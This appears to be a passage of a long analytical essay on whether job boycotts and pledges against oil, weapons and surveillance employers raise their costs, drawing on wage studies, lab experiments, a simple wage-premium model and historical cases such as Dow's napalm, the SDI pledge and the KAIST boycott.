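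The students chose a job at an oil drilling company 41.9% of the times they saw one, compared with 47.9% for natural gas and 59.9% for renewable energy. So they tended to avoid oil, but few could have refused it outright. Pay made a larger difference than the industry. They chose a job 63.5% of the time when it paid $85,000, but only 36.6% of the time when it paid $75,000. If the effect of pay is roughly proportional, an oil company could have offset its disadvantage against a renewable energy company by offering about $7,000 more.

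A company's ESG record mattered most. Students chose companies that an independent watchdog had recognised as leaders 68.4% of the time, and companies it had criticised 28.3% of the time. This is a problem for a boycott of the whole industry, because an oil company could improve its standing with these students without producing less oil. But the conclusion that ESG mattered more than pay depends on the salaries offered in the study, which differed by at most $10,000. Pay might well have mattered most if the gap had been $40,000.

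Because the researchers set the offers at random, the experiment is good evidence of what caused these choices, but it is weaker evidence about real careers. The students gave up nothing by choosing the greener company, and some were studying law or business and might never apply to an oil company. Houston's economy also relies heavily on oil, so students in London or Paris might be more hostile to the industry. Concern about pollution didn't seem to be growing, either. The share who said a company's efforts to reduce pollution were important when considering a job offer fell from 76% in a similar survey in 2018 to 72% in 2022.

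While 39% of the students said they would accept a lesser role or lower pay to work for a company that prioritised ESG, only 25% thought their classmates would. Some of the 39% probably overstated their willingness. But if students do underestimate how many others share their view, a public list of people who have signed a pledge could make them feel less alone in refusing.

### People who left the industry

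In an article for The Conversation, researchers described interviews with dozens of "climate quitters", people who had left the oil and gas industry because of environmental concerns. Most talked about the urgency of climate change. They had also seen their employers publicly promise a transition to clean energy while prioritizing other things internally. Many had first tried to change the company, for instance by joining a sustainability task force, and left when they felt it made little difference.

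Their accounts support the campaigners' doubts about reforming an oil company from within. They also show that a moral objection can outweigh a good job, since these people had been well paid and had enjoyed much of the work. However, the researchers chose them because they had left. Some engineers who stayed might feel they achieved something, and interviews with leavers cannot show how common it is to leave.

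The researchers also cited a 2022 survey of 10,000 energy professionals, in which 82% said they would consider leaving oil and gas within three years, and half of those hoped to go into renewables. Data on actual job changes show far fewer such moves. *Workers and the Green-Energy Transition* (Curtis, O'Kane and Park, 2024) used more than 130 million online work profiles to follow about 300 million job changes in America. Fewer than 1% of workers who left a "dirty" (carbon-intensive) job went to a "green" one, meaning a job that is part of the move away from carbon, such as work in electric vehicles. That rate had risen tenfold between 2005 and 2021.

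This rules out a mass move from dirty to green jobs, at least up to 2021, but people may still have quit over the climate, because a profile shows where they went and not why. A petroleum engineer who became a teacher because of the climate would not count as moving to a green job, while one who joined a solar company only for the salary would. The low rate may also reflect a shortage of green jobs, either overall or nearby. The study also misses students who never took a dirty job, the group that bans and pledges try to reach, because it starts with people who already had one.

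### The effect of bans and pledges

No published study seems to have measured what a campus recruitment ban or a career pledge does to hiring at oil and gas companies. The timing suggests that neither caused the big falls. The 61% fall in British graduates taking oil and gas jobs was over by 2017, five years before the first ban. Most Americans who graduated in petroleum engineering in 2022 had chosen the subject by 2018, three years before students at MIT launched their pledge. The campaigns could have discouraged some students since then, but national enrolment figures are too crude to show the loss of a few dozen people.

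Swansea would be a good place to start testing the effect of a ban, because it trains engineers and has both adopted and dropped one. Researchers could compare the share of its engineering graduates who joined oil companies before, during and after the ban with the share at a similar university that never had one. Even at Swansea, perhaps only a handful of graduates join the industry each year, so researchers might need to combine data from several universities to tell a real effect from chance.

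## What workers give up to avoid an employer they think harmful

Until somebody tests the effect of a ban at a university like Swansea, the best evidence on whether refusals cost employers anything comes from economists' estimates of how much pay people will give up to avoid an employer they think harmful, or to join one they admire. If the amount is large, a company with a bad reputation already has to pay higher wages, and a campaign that damages its reputation further could raise them again. If the amount is small, the company can overcome most people's objections by paying slightly more.

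### How reluctance raises pay

Adam Smith wrote in 1776 that opera singers and dancers earned "exorbitant rewards" partly because the public thought their work discreditable. He predicted that their pay would fall if opinion changed, because more people would apply. Schneider, Brun and Weber (2024), in *Sorting and Wage Premiums in Immoral Work*, turned this idea into a simple model, in which a worker accepts a job when:

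wage − effort − (aversion × immorality) ≥ value of the alternative

Effort is the burden of doing the job, and it is the same for everyone. Immorality is how morally wrong people in general think the job is, and is zero for an ordinary job. Aversion is how much this worker minds doing immoral work, and is zero for someone who doesn't care. The alternative is the worker's best other option.

The lowest wage a worker will accept is the value of their alternative, plus effort, plus their aversion to immoral work multiplied by the immorality of the job. For an ordinary job the last term is zero, so everyone with the same alternative has the same minimum. For a job that people disapprove of, the minimum also varies with each worker's aversion. An employer that pays all its recruits the same must pay enough to attract the marginal worker, the least willing person it needs to hire. The wage premium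 is that worker's aversion multiplied by the immorality of the job.

The premium therefore rises as people come to think worse of the job. But if enough workers care little or nothing about such things, they can fill all the posts and the premium almost disappears. The model also predicts sorting, in which the people who mind least take the job, like the waiters who took the Christmas shift. They all receive the premium needed to attract the marginal worker.

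### A pool of 1,000 graduates

Suppose that 1,000 graduates are qualified to work for an oil company and have equally good alternatives. They differ only in how much extra pay they would want to work there (their aversion times the job's immorality). These amounts are spread evenly from nothing to $50,000 a year, so each additional $5,000 attracts another 100 people. If the company needs 100 recruits, it pays a premium of $5,000.

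Now 200 of the graduates sign a career pledge and keep it whatever the company offers. If they are the 200 most averse, the premium doesn't change, because they all wanted at least $40,000, far more than the company would have paid. If the signers are a random 200, about 20 of them would have taken the job. The company must now find its 100 recruits among the remaining 800 graduates, so the premium rises to 100/800 of $50,000, or $6,250. The pledge then costs the company an extra $1,250 per recruit, or $125,000 a year.

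An employer that needs 900 of the 1,000 workers is far more exposed to a pledge. Without one, it pays a premium of $45,000. If the 200 most averse workers refuse at any wage, 800 remain and 100 posts stay empty. The premium then falls to $40,000, which is enough to attract all 800. A researcher who looked only at pay would wrongly conclude that hiring had become easier.

| Who refuses at any wage | Premium if the employer needs 100 | Premium if the employer needs 900 |
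|---|---|---|
| Nobody | $5,000 | $45,000 |
| The 200 most averse | $5,000 | $40,000, with 100 posts empty |
| 200 at random | $6,250 | $50,000, with 100 posts empty |
| The 200 least averse | $15,000 | $50,000, with 100 posts empty |

A pledge by the 200 least averse graduates would triple the smaller employer's premium, but they are the least likely to sign. Signatures from people who strongly dislike the employer can leave posts empty at a company that needs nearly everyone who is qualified, but they do no harm to one with plenty of other candidates.

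Most oil companies probably resemble the employer that needs 100, because they can hire mechanical and chemical engineers as well as petroleum engineers. If the company in the example found another 200 qualified people with the same range of views, that would cancel the effect of the random pledge and return the premium to $5,000.

A campaign can also raise the premium without collecting signatures, by persuading people that the job is worse than they thought. If every graduate came to want a premium 50% larger, the premium for 100 recruits would rise to $7,500, more than with the random pledge. This works only if the marginal worker already has some objection. If 300 of the 1,000 don't mind the work, the company can fill its 100 posts from that group and pay no premium, however strongly the others feel. The even spread in the example is invented, so we need real data to find out how many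 people object and how strongly.

### Pay in industries with bad and good reputations

Swiss employers in industries seen as immoral seem to pay more. Schneider and colleagues asked 177 students in Zurich to rate 20 industries from very moral to very immoral, then compared the ratings with wages recorded in the Swiss Labour Force Survey between 2010 and 2016. The students rated weapons manufacture worst, followed by tobacco and gambling. After adjusting for age, sex, education, experience and other factors, hourly pay was 14.8% higher for each standard deviation (a typical difference between industries) of perceived immorality.

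The economists had chosen these industries themselves and worried that they might have picked ones that suited their theory. So they asked research assistants who didn't know the study's purpose to name the most moral and most immoral industries, and added 40 others at random. With this new list, the premium was 7.4% using students' ratings and 9.1% using ratings from 303 people broadly representative of the Swiss public.

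The economists' first estimate included banks and lenders among the suspect industries, and Swiss banks may pay well for reasons unrelated to morality. In a separate check on weapons, tobacco and gambling alone, pay was between 12% and 29% higher than in other industries. So banking can't account for the whole premium, but arms manufacturers may still differ from other employers in ways the survey doesn't record.

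*The Sustainability Wage Gap* (Krueger, Metzger and Wu, 2020) examines whether people accept less pay to work for employers they think good for the environment, rather than to avoid harmful ones. The latest version, released in July 2026, uses official records of the whole Swedish private-sector workforce from 2001 to 2017. The economists recruited 300 people online to rate 95 industries for environmental sustainability, and classed the top fifth, including recycling, water supply and education, as highly sustainable. The main results cover only men, because the economists used scores from military enlistment tests to allow for differences in reasoning and temperament. They found consistent results for women using estimated scores.

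Workers in the most sustainable industries earned about 8% less than similar workers in the same occupation elsewhere. In occupations found in almost every industry, such as receptionist or accountant, the gap was about 13%. These occupations are especially useful to compare because an accountant at a coal company doesn't go down the mine, so the company doesn't need to pay him extra for danger.

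The gap was only about 5% among men who had worked both in highly sustainable industries and in others, compared with nearly 10% among men who had worked in only one of the two groups. The economists got the 5% figure by following the same man from job to job, which removes any lasting difference in ability. They got 5% again when they compared these movers with one another without following individuals. This suggests that the gap is smaller for movers because they are different people, perhaps with weaker views about the environment, and not because differences in ability had inflated the larger estimate. The gap was also about 5% among men who had been at firms just before mass layoffs, and so had less choice about when to move.

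### Rival explanations for the Swedish gap

Workers may accept lower pay for reasons other than conscience. *Polarization, Purpose and Profit* (Ferreira and Nikolowa, 2026) cites an estimate that differences in jobs' non-pay features account for two-thirds of the earnings inequality that depends on which firm people work for. Those features include hours, safety and everything else that makes a job pleasant or unpleasant, so an employer's environmental reputation is only one of many possible reasons for a difference in pay.

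Krueger and colleagues tested several possible explanations for the lower pay in greener industries. Better career prospects don't explain it, because men who worked in a highly sustainable industry at 30 earned between 1% and 3% less at ages 40 to 55, wherever they worked by then. Pay grew a little faster for people who stayed with a greener employer, but after more than ten years they still earned about 4% less. Shorter hours and job security don't explain the gap either. Full-time staff in greener industries were less likely than others to work under 40 hours a week, and they faced a higher risk of losing their jobs. When the economists allowed for sick leave, hospital stays, dismissals and similar records, the gap shrank to 6.4%.

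These checks deal well with the most obvious alternative explanations, but less well with the possibility that polluting industries have more profit to share with all their workers, including receptionists. Comparing firms within the same industry helps with this problem and gives smaller wage gaps. The firm with the best environmental rating in its industry paid about 4% less than its competitors, and only 1.6% less when the economists followed individual workers. An employer's own environmental record may therefore lower the wages it pays by well under 8%.

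The Swedish gap also varied with pay, from about 16% near the bottom of the wage distribution to 3% near the top. That is discouraging for a boycott by highly paid specialists, who might seem best able to afford to turn down a job on principle.

### Experiments that change only the harm

Wage records can't prove that disapproval causes higher pay, because no two industries differ only in their morality. Schneider and colleagues avoided this problem by creating small labour markets in a Zurich laboratory in 2017, with 240 participants. Over 15 rounds, the six workers in each market named the wages they would accept, while a computer acted as the employers.

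In 28 of the 40 markets, the worker's job was to deceive a "client", a real person whom the researchers recruited later. The worker had to write a message recommending an option as the best for saving children and for the client's own earnings. The option actually paid the client nothing and removed one child's malaria treatment from a donation to UNICEF. In the other 12 markets, workers wrote the same message about an option that really did help. After each round, everyone saw the others' photographs, jobs and earnings.

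Pay for the honest job settled at around 2.90 Swiss francs (about the same in dollars). The dishonest job paid about 2.60 francs more on average. The difference grew over the rounds, even though workers who refused it could watch others collect the extra pay. Employers also filled fewer of the dishonest jobs, so in this experiment refusal prevented some of the harm.

Participants who had been honest in an earlier game were more likely to refuse the dishonest work. Before the markets opened, participants had played a dice game in which they could earn more by lying, at the expense of another player and the UNICEF donation. Of the 240 participants, 66 lied for gain. In the markets for dishonest work, these liars offered to work 91% of the time, compared with 62% for the others, and were 27 percentage points more likely to have a job in any round. In the markets for honest work, the two groups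 behaved alike. More than a fifth of the non-liars never offered to do the dishonest job, although they could have asked for up to 50 francs.

The result is good evidence that disapproval by itself can raise wages, but weaker evidence of how large the effect is in real careers. Turning down a few francs in an afternoon is much easier than turning down a salary, and the experimental task, lying to people at the expense of sick children, is unlike most ordinary jobs.

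*Polarizing Corporations* (Colonnelli, McQuade and colleagues, 2024) tested more realistic jobs with Catho, a large Brazilian recruitment site. Each of 1,206 job-seekers scored 20 job adverts from 1 to 7. They knew the adverts were invented, but they had a reason to answer honestly because they also knew Catho would use their scores to send them suitable real vacancies. The researchers randomly varied the pay, the benefits and whether the advert mentioned a good environmental, social or governance record or a certificate such as B Corp status.

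Mentioning such a record or certificate increased a job's appeal as much as a pay rise of 426 reais a month, or about 10% of the respondents' average wage. It was worth about 60% as much as permission to work from home. Claims about the environment had a clear effect, while claims about social policies or governance did not.

Job-seekers without a degree showed almost no preference for these employers, and neither did political conservatives or people who weren't white. In a model based on the experiment, the researchers estimated that a good record was worth about 15% of pay to skilled workers and little more than 1% to unskilled ones. Campaigns aimed at graduates therefore seem to have chosen a receptive audience. However, the adverts praised good employers but never criticised bad ones, and rating an advert highly is easier than accepting a lower salary.

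### When a reputation changes

Campaigners want to worsen an employer's reputation, so studies that track a change come closer to what they are trying to do. In *When Disaster Strikes*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2025) examined hiring in American counties after severe floods, fires and storms. They expected people who had just lived through a climate disaster to care more about an employer's environmental record.

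In the six months after a disaster, vacancies in affected counties stayed open 1.3% longer at firms with poor environmental scores, compared with greener firms and with counties that had no disaster. That is about half a day for a post that usually takes 40 days to fill. The effect was stronger where more people believed in climate change. It also appeared in neighbouring counties that suffered much less damage, which suggests that disruption to business was not the main cause.

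The firms with poor scores also hired weaker recruits after a disaster, judging by online job profiles, and their existing staff became more likely to leave for greener employers. Huang and colleagues found no significant difference between the two groups of firms in how salaries or the number of advertised jobs changed. The firms with poor scores seem to have waited slightly longer and accepted weaker candidates instead of paying more, so the effect would not have shown up in a study of wages alone.

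Krueger and colleagues followed individual Swedish firms and found that earnings were about 1.5% higher in years when a firm attracted new bad publicity about its environmental, social or governance record. Firms might have had to pay more to keep staff as their reputations worsened. But the earnings included bonuses, and some firms may have paid people extra for dealing with the crisis.

### Why there is no figure for oil companies

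None of these studies isolates the premium that an oil company pays because people disapprove of it. The 20 industries that the Zurich students rated did not include oil, gas or mining. The students rated the mining company Glencore as immoral as the tobacco company Philip Morris, and the petrol retailer Tamoil nearly as immoral, but the economists had no wage figures for individual companies. Respondents in the Swedish study put oil and gas extraction among the ten least sustainable industries, but the 8% gap is between the greenest industries and all the others, most of which have nothing to do with oil. The Brazilian experiment tested only good news about employers. Huang and colleagues used scores that compare each firm with others in its own industry, so an oil company that pollutes less than its rivals could count as green.

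The closest estimate comes from the hypothetical job offers at the University of Houston. To offset its disadvantage, an oil company would have had to pay about $7,000 more, or roughly 9% of the salaries offered. That is similar to the Swedish and Brazilian figures.

The studies also don't measure the effect of a campaign. Weapons and tobacco companies acquired their reputations over decades, and the change that Huang and colleagues examined was caused by the weather. Even if an oil company does pay 8% extra because of its reputation, a ban or pledge would be responsible only for what it added to that premium. On the typical British graduate salary of £33,000, 8% is about £2,600 a year. A campaign that made the premium a tenth larger would cost the company about £260 a year for each recruit.

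Researchers could get closer to an answer by tracking the pay of accountants and IT staff at oil companies. Other industries employ people in the same jobs, so it would be easier to separate the effect of reputation from extra pay for danger or rare skills. If their pay rose relative to that of similar staff at other large industrial companies after the campaigns began, in both good and bad years for oil, that would suggest stigma was costing the oil companies money.

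### Refusing when it does no good

Critics of boycotts often say that refusing a job is pointless because somebody else will take it. Schneider and colleagues ran a second experiment, with 354 participants in autumn 2023, in which the harmful work would be done whether or not a participant refused it. Each round had four harmful jobs, and a computer did the work if too few people wanted them. Workers in these jobs had to choose a false statement about gun deaths, which the researchers would later show to Americans. They also took money from a donation to Everytown, a gun safety group, and gave it to the National Rifle Association, which campaigns against gun controls.

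Refusing a harmful job could not reduce the number of such jobs, but a worker who took one could reduce the damage by giving up 0.20 francs of pay. That worker would move 0.40 francs to the gun lobby, whereas the computer always moved 0.60. In other markets, workers spread a true statement and moved money towards gun safety, and they could give up the same amount to do more good. Anyone who cared only about results should have found the two kinds of job equally attractive.

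People who had been honest in the dice game offered to do the harmful work 79% of the time, compared with 97% for those who had lied. When honest people did offer, they asked for higher pay than the liars. The liars were 21.5 percentage points more likely to get the harmful jobs, but no more likely to get the beneficial ones. Harmful work paid about 0.55 francs more than beneficial work on average. One participant gave up the session's earnings and left, despite knowing that this would not change the final donations.

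These people apparently wanted to avoid taking part in something wrong, whatever the consequences. If graduates feel the same way about oil companies, telling them the company will find someone else may not change their minds. That could make a boycott last longer, but it also means many refusals are not evidence that refusing works.

Participants in this experiment demanded more pay for harmful work than for a neutral task, but did not accept less for beneficial work. The Brazilian job-seekers, however, did value good employers. Since attraction and aversion can differ this much, it is risky to estimate the wage premium an oil company pays from the wage discount a green company gets.

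### Whether the least scrupulous take over

A more serious objection is that refusal leaves harmful companies in the hands of people who don't care about the harm. The evidence that workers sort themselves this way is fairly strong. Both laboratory experiments support it, and the people who had lied in the first dice game also said they were more willing than the others to work for companies with bad reputations. In Sweden, workers in the greenest industries scored higher on the army's tests and were more likely to live in places where the Green Party does well. They were also three times as likely to have a degree, though this must partly reflect the kind of work those industries do.

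Sorting matters most if scrupulous people behave better once they have the job, as they did in the second experiment. Across harmful and beneficial jobs combined, honest workers chose the costly, more generous option 40% of the time, compared with 16% for liars. So when an honest person turned down a harmful job and a liar or the computer did it instead, the gun lobby probably got more money.

Schneider and colleagues also found, unexpectedly, that people who took the harmful job chose the more generous option about 34% of the time, twice as often as people who took the beneficial one. Higher pay may have made generosity easier to afford, and some workers may have been trying to make up for taking the job. This offers some reassurance that people who accept harmful work can still behave well in it. But it doesn't answer the objection, which is about who does the harmful job, and on that comparison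 honest people still did better than liars.

Even so, a pledge need not make a company's staff less scrupulous. In the example of the 1,000 graduates, before anyone signed, the company hired the 100 people who minded the work least. When a random 200 sign, it replaces the signers it has lost with people who want more money because they mind the work more. The average aversion of its recruits rises from $2,500 to $3,125. In the model, the job's stigma leads the company to hire less scrupulous people.

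This conclusion depends on the company recruiting from the same pool. If it hires abroad or retrains people who have no objection to the work, its staff may become less scrupulous after all. Some graduates may also demand higher pay because they have better offers elsewhere, not because of conscience.

The model also leaves out the person to whom the objection applies most, someone who dislikes the company but would work there at an ordinary salary to change it. If she signs a pledge, the company may lose an internal critic and hire somebody who would never complain. The size of the loss depends on how much she could have changed in the job. In the experiment, any worker could cut the payment to the gun lobby by a third. A junior engineer at an oil company rarely has that much discretion. But a senior manager at an arms company may be able to stop sales to a war zone, so refusing that job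 on principle could do more harm than good.

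## Refusals of weapons and surveillance work: Dow Chemical, missile defence, Palantir and KAIST

Students and scientists were refusing to work for weapons makers decades before students began boycotting oil companies. The older campaigns are long over, so it is easier to see what they achieved. One of the best known began in 1966, when American students tried to stop Dow Chemical from making napalm, a jellied petrol that sticks to whatever it burns, for the Vietnam War.

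### Dow Chemical and napalm

Dow won a contract to make napalm in 1965, after the Air Force adopted a recipe based on polystyrene, a plastic that Dow already made in bulk. Students for a Democratic Society, a left-wing student group, rallied at Dow's headquarters in August 1966, and the first campus march followed at Berkeley that October, according to the Global Nonviolent Action Database's *US Students Campaign to Stop Dow Chemical Company From Manufacturing Napalm (1967-1969)*. The protesters wanted Dow to stop making napalm and universities to keep its recruiters off campus.

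Dow planned to send recruiters to 330 colleges and interview more than 11,000 students in the 1967–68 school year, according to *Dow Will Direct Its Efforts Toward a Better Tomorrow*, a statement by its president, H. D. Doan. In October 1967, police with clubs broke up a sit-in against the company at the University of Wisconsin, and dozens of people were hurt. At Harvard, 250 students shut a Dow laboratory director in a conference room for seven hours, TIME reported.

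A boycott had a fair chance of hurting Dow because the chemical engineers it wanted to hire were scarce. According to the company, fewer than 4,000 had earned bachelor's or master's degrees at American universities in a recent year, and fewer than 2,400 of those were available for work. Most of the rest were continuing their studies or joining the military.

Yet Dow's recruiters interviewed 9,595 students between September and March, about 10% more than a year earlier, according to a later article in TIME. College placement officers thought the demonstrations might have made students more interested in the company. Many students went to an interview just to defy the demonstrators, or because they thought Dow had as much right to recruit as anyone else.

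Some students may have interviewed with Dow only to annoy the protesters outside, so the number of interviews exaggerates its success in recruiting. In November 1967 the company was hiring graduates at only about the same pace as the year before. A year later, after at least 188 demonstrations, its recruiters said top students were as responsive as ever, according to Technician's *Dow Still Makes Napalm* (1968).

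All these figures came from Dow, which had an interest in making the protests look useless. But its chief recruiter, Ramon Rolf, admitted he was afraid of missing the "real bright, sensitive individual" who would not fight through a mob to meet him. Doan made a similar point about a great scientist who might refuse to be interviewed. If Dow lost such a person, its interview totals would not have shown it.

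The protests did far more damage to Dow's reputation. In a company survey in 1966, no students associated Dow with military products. Two years later, over 90% knew that it made napalm, and most believed it was the country's largest supplier of war materials, although it ranked 75th.

Dow could have ended the protests at almost no financial cost, because napalm brought in less than half of one per cent of its sales and employed about 100 of its 35,000 staff. But Dow's managers thought that stopping would mean letting down their country in wartime. The board reviewed the decision and chose to continue, on the grounds that a company should supply soldiers with what they need if it can. Doan still held that view in November 1968, although by then he wanted American troops to leave Vietnam immediately.

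Dow stopped making napalm in 1969 because it lost the contract. It finished its last order in May, and American Electric of Los Angeles won the next contract, worth about $10 million, according to a news agency report in the State News (1969). The report dates the lost bid to late October, but the Global Nonviolent Action Database dates it to June, perhaps because production had just ended. An anti-war group of clergy and laymen said it had heard that Dow bid high on purpose. Dow denied this and said it would bid for future contracts.

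There is no direct evidence that Dow deliberately bid too high, but doing so would have been a discreet way to stop making napalm. Its leaders had told shareholders that May that the company was losing money on napalm and that the publicity hurt it, and they would hardly have admitted afterwards to losing the bid on purpose. Either way, the armed forces still got napalm, because another company took Dow's place, even though Dow had been the only producer two years earlier.

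### Universities that wanted the work

Universities were replaceable too. By the end of the 1960s, students and staff at MIT, Harvard and other leading universities were protesting against military research on campus. *Scientists and the Ethics of Cold War Weapons Research* (Bridger, 2011) describes how Asa Knowles, the president of Northeastern University in Boston, saw these protests as an opportunity. In 1970 he told company representatives, including some from Dow, that his students were more sympathetic to business and that firms hiring them could avoid "many of the extremist attitudes" found elsewhere. Northeastern greatly expanded its research contracts, including military ones, over the following decade.

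The Pentagon was also looking for new partners. Its Project THEMIS gave $88 million over three years to universities in 42 states, choosing departments that had done little defence research. Bridger cites James Katz, who wrote a book on presidents and science policy and thought that protest at the usual universities was one reason for the programme. Another was that the government had wanted to spread research money more widely since 1965. Even so, the result was sorting among institutions, as the universities that objected least to military work ended up doing more of it.

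### The pledge against "Star Wars"

Physicists organised the next big refusal. In 1983 President Reagan proposed a shield against nuclear missiles. The resulting programme, the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), which critics called Star Wars, began to offer research money to universities. According to Physics Today, David Wright and Lisbeth Gronlund began circulating a petition at Cornell University in June 1985 in which signers promised not to take the money. The organisers soon merged it with a similar petition from the University of Illinois.

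Thomsen (2018) reprints the joint text in *The Strategic Defense Initiative*. The signers argued that no shield could reliably protect the population, that a partial one would speed up the arms race, and that SDI would bring military secrecy into universities. They pledged "neither to solicit nor accept SDI funds". They said that a researcher who took the money would lend a university's reputation to the programme when its managers wanted prestigious partners to impress Congress. Their main aim was therefore to deny SDI their endorsement, and any shortage of researchers would have been an added benefit.

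By October 1985 the pledge had reached more than 40 campuses, and most of the physics faculty at 12 of them had signed, according to The Harvard Crimson's *A Commendable Stand* (1985). By May 1986, 3,700 faculty members and 2,800 graduate students had signed, with majorities in 59 physics departments (Physics Today's *APS and Academy members polled on SDI; physicists mobilize*). That October the total was nearly 7,000, including almost 60% of the combined faculties of 20 leading physics departments, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Scientists lining up for and against Reagan's 'star wars'*.

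The share who took the pledge varied widely between departments. It was about a third among Harvard's physicists in the first autumn, but 53 of 73 at Illinois and three-quarters at Princeton, according to NZPA-Reuter's *Scientists vow to spurn 'star wars'*. No pledge against an oil company is known to have attracted nearly as large a share of a profession.

The signers were also making a real sacrifice, unlike a student who never wanted to work for Shell. Physicists depend on grants, and SDI was one of the fastest-growing sources. The signers risked losing other funding too. Donald Hicks, a senior Pentagon official, had told senators that he was "not particularly interested" in funding people who openly rejected the department's aims, even for basic research.

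### Whether SDI ran short of researchers

SDI depended much less on universities than the length of the petition suggests. GAO's *Strategic Defense Initiative Program* (1986), a fact sheet by Congress's audit office, breaks down $959 million of the programme's contracts for 1985. Companies received 83% of the money, national laboratories 7% and universities 1.9%, or $18.6 million. The data were incomplete, but even if the true share for universities had been three times as large, most of the work would have continued without them.

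The physicists' colleagues were also less reluctant to take SDI money. At Cornell, where the petition began, the director of electrical engineering estimated that between a fifth and a quarter of his faculty were interested in SDI contracts. Charles reports in *Low Profile for SDI Work on Campus* that one Cornell engineer, J. R. Shealy, used the money to study how to grow semiconductor crystals, which he wanted to do anyway. The SDI office that dealt with universities and small firms planned to spend $111 million in 1986, up from $28 million the year before, so it evidently expected to find takers.

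Many physicists who opposed the shield did not object to research on it. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a group critical of SDI, paid for a telephone poll of 549 randomly chosen physicists. They opposed deploying a system by 62% to 23%, but favoured basic laboratory research by 77% to 21%. Basic research was most of what universities could contribute, so the pledge mainly asked physicists to refuse work that most of their profession favoured. Some signers presumably thought the research harmless and refused it as a protest.

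Scientists in government and industrial laboratories, where much more of the work took place, did not join the pledge. They had little control over which programme paid them, so for some, refusing SDI money would have meant resigning. Instead, they wrote a letter asking Congress to limit SDI to exploratory research, and more than 2,000 current and former laboratory staff had signed it by October 1986. The pledge therefore spread furthest among people who could refuse SDI money without losing their jobs.

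Outside pressure may even have made those who stayed more committed. Bridger cites the anthropologist Hugh Gusterson, who studied weapons scientists at the Livermore laboratory in California, where anti-nuclear protesters held daily vigils at the gates. He concluded that the protests made many of the scientists more confident that their work was ethical, because they believed it kept the peace. Dow's defiant interviewees had reacted similarly.

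### What Congress did

The organisers hoped to slow SDI down. John Kogut, a physicist at Illinois who helped to start the pledge, said that slower growth would give Congress time to reassess the programme, and he expected it to be scuttled. SDI's growth did slow, but the programme was not scuttled.

| Fiscal year | SDI budget | Growth on the year before |
|---|---|---|
| 1985 | $1.4 billion | |
| 1986 | $2.8 billion | 97% |
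| 1987 | $3.5 billion | 27% |
| 1988 | $3.9 billion | 11% |

The first two figures are from the GAO. Congress cut the administration's 1987 request from $4.8 billion to $3.5 billion, according to Scribner's *The SDI Quick Fix Is Fading Fast*. For 1988 the administration wanted $5.7 billion, and negotiators from the two houses settled on $3.9 billion, according to the Los Angeles Times' *'Star Wars' May Harm Economy, Research Group Says*. These sources may not count the same spending, so the growth rates are approximate. Congress gave SDI well below what Reagan asked for, but SDI's funding in 1988 was still nearly three times what it was in the year the pledge began.

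It is hard to say how much of this the pledge achieved. Scribner thought members of Congress had lost faith in the technology after studies by respected experts, and were angry at the administration for reinterpreting a treaty with the Soviet Union that restricted missile defences. The government was also short of money. Some physicists who signed the pledge also criticised SDI in other ways, so it is hard to separate the effect of their refusal from that of their arguments.

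Scientists had fought an earlier missile defence system by argument alone, and Bridger credits their largely technical objections with turning Congress against it around 1970. Four former presidential science advisers testified against the system, and their authority came partly from having worked for the government.

The pledge does seem to have made it harder for SDI's managers to keep presenting interest from universities as a sign of scientific support, since thousands of physicists had signed it. Supporters of the programme set up a rival group, the Science and Engineering Committee for a Secure World, but it had only about 100 members. Simon Worden, an SDI official, said his office had taken note of the physicists' "strong feelings", but that only a small percentage of technical people had signed and very little SDI work was basic research. He was probably right on both points, and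 they are good reasons to think the programme could find staff, but they don't address the physicists' claim that SDI wouldn't work.

Some critics of SDI disliked the boycott. In *SDI Boycott Violates Academic Freedom*, Jack Ruina, an MIT engineer who had deep concerns about the programme's goals, urged "extreme caution" about putting pressure on colleagues. A young physicist may not feel free to take SDI money, or to leave the petition unsigned, if most of the professors who will decide on her promotion have signed it, even though a voluntary promise takes away nobody's freedom to do research. The signers could reply that SDI also threatened academic freedom, since the military might classify research results.

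### The boycott of KAIST

In April 2018 a much smaller group took five days to get what it asked for from KAIST, one of South Korea's top universities. In February, KAIST had opened a research centre for defence and artificial intelligence with Hanwha Systems, an arms company. According to Meyer (2018), in *AI Experts Threaten to Boycott a University*, local media reported that the centre would produce software for "AI-based" missiles, unmanned submarines and armed quadcopters by the end of the year.

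Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, organised an open letter signed by more than 50 people from 30 countries, including Stuart Russell of Berkeley, one of the best-known researchers in the field. Crowder (2018) reported in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that the signers would boycott "all collaborations with any part of KAIST" until its president assured them that the centre would not develop autonomous weapons. They would not visit KAIST, host its staff or take part in its research, according to TRT World's *AI researchers end ban after S Korean university says no*. The demand covered only weapons without "meaningful human control", so KAIST could meet it and still do other military research.

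KAIST answered within hours. Its president, Sung-Chul Shin, said he was saddened by the threat and denied any intention to work on lethal autonomous weapons. He promised that KAIST would do no research "counter to human dignity", including work on autonomous weapons that lacked meaningful human control, according to Times Higher Education's *Korean university warned of boycott over 'killer robot' fears*. Walsh consulted the other signers, who accepted the assurances. They called off the boycott on 9 April, according to an update to Conn (2018), *AI and Robotics Researchers Boycott South Korea Tech Institute*.

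The boycott brought KAIST some bad publicity around the world, but KAIST probably lost no collaborations, because the boycott ended before many visits or joint projects could have been cancelled.

### Whether KAIST gave anything up

Shin said the centre would work on logistics, unmanned navigation and an aviation training system, none of which is a weapon that chooses its own targets. If KAIST had never planned to build such weapons, the promise the researchers won did not change its plans.

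The earlier descriptions sound more warlike. A February post, since deleted, announced projects that included "AI-based command and decision systems" and an unmanned submarine, according to IFLScience's *AI researchers sign open letter calling for boycott of South Korean university*. Hanwha's record also worried the researchers, who said the company had developed cluster munitions and an autonomous sentry robot, according to Times Higher Education's *Korean university 'killer robots' boycott called off*.

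These accounts conflict less than they appear to. Shin's "unmanned navigation" could easily be the software for the submarine, and a submarine without a crew may carry only sensors. A command system might recommend a target and leave the decision to an officer, which many people would call meaningful human control. The armed quadcopters are harder to reconcile with Shin's list, but they come from press reports that he rejected.

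KAIST most likely planned military research close to what the boycotters feared, but had no firm plan for a weapon that would kill without human approval. It may then have described the work more carefully and carried on. The deleted post is consistent with this, though it could also mean that KAIST dropped a project. Finding out would require comparing the centre's later work with the February list.

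The promise could still have been useful, because research on navigation or object recognition can drift towards weapons over time, and KAIST would now be embarrassed if anyone found it working on one. But the researchers had asked only for an assurance. They did not define meaningful human control, ask to inspect the centre or require KAIST to end its partnership with Hanwha.

### Students against Palantir

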